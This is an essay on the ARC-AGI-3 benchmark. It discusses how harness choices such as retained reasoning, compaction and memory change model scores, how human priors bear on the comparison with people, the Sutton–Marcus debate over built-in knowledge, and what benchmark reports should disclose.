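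The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but not on others. But the Duke team hadn't seen tr87 either, so the 97.1% is evidence that their harness did carry over to at least one new game. Also, bp35 is harder. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 2 of 14 people solved it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

The foundation's better argument was that its own harness scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which shows that a harness can contain the whole answer. The official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The best score at launch was 0.50%.

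In May, the foundation studied 160 runs by two newer models, which still scored below 1%. It attributed the low scores to three systematic errors in the models' reasoning (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the trouble to the test set-up. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 full grids of 4,096 cells. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching its end.

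OpenAI switched on two settings that its products already use. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't report the effect of each setting alone.

Some of the coverage wrongly compared scores from different sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3%, which came from the public games, with an official 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the harder private games. Opus 5 might well have beaten 38.3% on the public games.

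In a reply quoted in the same article, Chollet still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He now accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness retains the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The foundation now reports results from both harnesses.

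More results followed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Private | 81.2% | 97.7% |

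The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the models keep their reasoning. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the standard one. That page also lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column, although they come from different harnesses. The like-for-like improvement, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, is from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in under two months.

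### Does memory give away the answer?

The original rule excluded both general memory and hand-written strategies, but only the strategies can give the model part of the solution in advance. Suppose a game has coloured switches that open gates. If a person writes a harness with the instruction to press each switch once and watch the gates, that person has supplied part of the solution. A general memory starts empty, and the model adds only what it sees or works out during the game.

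Swapping the model is a simple way to check whether a harness contains the answers. The harness that replays human moves would score 100% with any model, or with none, so it must contain them. Scores with memory depend on the model, because memory is of little use to a model that can't work out the game. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98.6% on the harder private ones at the same "max" reasoning level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code tools, at only 5.2% on the public games.

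It's less clear which part of the memory matters. When the testers set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the other. If that setting really produces no hidden reasoning, there was none to retain, and most of the gain must have come from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation.

The foundation still has good reason to keep the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. But people playing the games remember their last move without taking notes, so the harness with memory seems a fairer way to compare models with people.

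Many harnesses give the model more help than memory but less than a finished strategy. One community entry, Retrodict, requires the model to check any rule it proposes against everything that has happened so far before making another move. Its author reports 99.9% on the public games. This requirement contains no facts about any particular game and would be useful to a scientist in any field. But ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test four skills: exploring, modelling the game, setting goals and planning. Checking a model of the game against the evidence is part of the second skill, so the harness supplies some of what the benchmark measures. Providing memory doesn't do this, because memory isn't one of the four skills.

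It also matters who wrote the strategy. In a set-up that allowed code, Astra wrote its own maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. If a person had supplied these programs, they would have given the model the answers. Because Astra wrote them, they are part of what it worked out, though the score reflects the model and its tools together.

Chollet draws the line according to what a feature was made for. This is a sensible test, but it gets harder to apply as a benchmark becomes famous. A company can develop memory for its customers and still tune it on ARC-AGI-3. It can also train a model on similar games, which puts the strategy into the weights, where outsiders can't read it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from public harnesses will end up inside commercial models. Banning a harness that everyone can inspect may therefore just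 hide its prior knowledge inside a model.

### What human players bring

ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people, who have priors of their own. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much these priors help people play. They made a simple game with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door, then masked the visual cues one type at a time. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, objects blended into the background, or things that worked the same way no longer looked alike.

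People finished the original game in about two minutes but took more than 20 when some of the cues were removed, even though the rules and the route stayed the same. General priors, such as expecting the scene to contain objects and similar-looking things to behave similarly, mattered more than knowing what a ladder or a key is for. A reinforcement-learning agent did about as well when the objects were unrecognisable, because it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders.

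The designers of ARC-AGI-3 removed the more specific cues by banning keys and flowers. They deliberately kept the general cues, which helped Dubey and colleagues' players the most. Humans and AI got the same prompt, and ARC Prize says they received identical information, but people saw a picture while the models in OpenAI's experiment received each grid as text. The human participants were also adults, and many had presumably played video games.

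The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people solved each game. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on those games.

The human baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. When Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, so it beat a fairly strong group of players. This is evidence that Astra needs few moves in a new game, but not that it learns from less experience than a person overall, because the count leaves out everything either of them learned before the first move.

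### How much knowledge to build in

The wider disagreement is about whether designers should put human knowledge into learning systems at all. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against it in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first but later held progress back, and general methods that could use more computation overtook their systems. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

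The history of ARC-AGI gives Sutton some support. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and such programs dominated for another three years. In 2024, neural networks that kept training on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5%. By late 2026, several general-purpose models had scored 98.5%, though familiarity with the puzzles may account for part of that score.

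The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the successful systems contain as little built-in knowledge as they seem to. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as having learned Go without human knowledge, because it trained only on games against itself. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus replied that its designers had given it the rules, a method of searching through possible moves, and a network architecture suited to a board. AlphaGo Zero learned its strategy but not how to search. Marcus argues for building in more knowledge, including representations of objects, places and causes, which is close to the Core Knowledge list.

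Sutton and Marcus mostly agree on what was in the program but disagree about whether tree search is a general method or a piece of innate knowledge. It can reasonably be both. DeepMind's later program MuZero kept the tree search, but it planned with a learned model of how each game works instead of the real rules. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, so planning with the given rules was convenient but not necessary, at least for those games.

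The case for priors is stronger for robots because they gather experience slowly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A robot that tried one grasp every ten seconds would need about a year and a half of nonstop work to make as many attempts. Leslie Kaelbling argued in *The foundation of efficient robot learning* (2020) that innate structure lets a robot learn from less data and makes it more robust.

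In *Differentiable Particle Filters* (2018), Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock studied how a robot can keep track of where it is. They built in the two steps of a standard method, which predicts the new position from the robot's movement and then corrects it using the camera. The robot learned everything else from data. This reduced error rates by about 80% in some experiments. The system also kept working when the robot moved differently than it had in training, while a general-purpose network did not.

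Sutton could reply that simulators make experience easy to collect, as they did for OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. That works where the simulation is good enough, but the laws of motion built into the simulator are then part of the prior knowledge.

Much of this disagreement goes away once people say whether they want a working system or a demonstration of learning, because supplied knowledge weakens only the demonstration. Sutton's historical argument is about which research succeeds over decades, so it doesn't settle whether to supply knowledge in either case.

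The foundation measures the two aims separately. The official leaderboard measures general models with limited help, while the community leaderboard and the prize competition accept systems that people built for the puzzles. In December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Competitors had to run their systems without internet access, so they couldn't use the large commercial models. Tufa Labs' 72.56% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the competition allowed help that the official leaderboard excludes but ruled out models that the leaderboard accepts.

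### What to disclose

Readers can only tell which kind of result they are looking at if the people reporting it describe the help. They don't need the full inventory of priors each time, but they do need the parts that could change how they read the score. Here is what that would involve for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%:

| What to disclose | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Which tasks, and who could see them | Private games, with a small risk of leaks because the model ran on its owner's servers |
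| What the system was told | That it was playing a game and should win |
| What the harness added, and what it was made for | Retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI offers for general use |
| The score with less help | 62.7% with the standard harness |
| How many settings the testers tried | Six reasoning levels with each harness |
| Cost | $18,817 |
| Who the human comparison includes | People who completed the level, on their first try at the game |
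| Training on similar tasks | Not covered in the foundation's announcement |

The number of settings matters because 99.9% was the best of six results. The others with the same harness ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%, so picking the best made little difference. It would have made more difference with the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The last row is the most serious gap. After what happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a developer should say whether it trained the model on ARC-AGI games or imitations of them, and whether it used the public games to choose settings. Saying "we don't know" is also useful, because readers then know to rely more on new tasks.

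Developers should also keep a record of changes to published figures. TNW reports that OpenAI altered five numbers in its GPT-6 announcement after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Such changes can be innocent, like a late correction to the grading, but readers can't judge that without a note saying what changed and why.

The code is also worth publishing, because a description of a harness can leave out an important line. ARC Prize requires competitors to release their solutions before they receive their official private scores, so they can't base what they reveal on the result. Companies won't release their models on those terms, but they could release the prompts, the harness and the complete records of play. Others could then rerun the test with a weaker model, or with the memory switched off, and see how much of the score remains.
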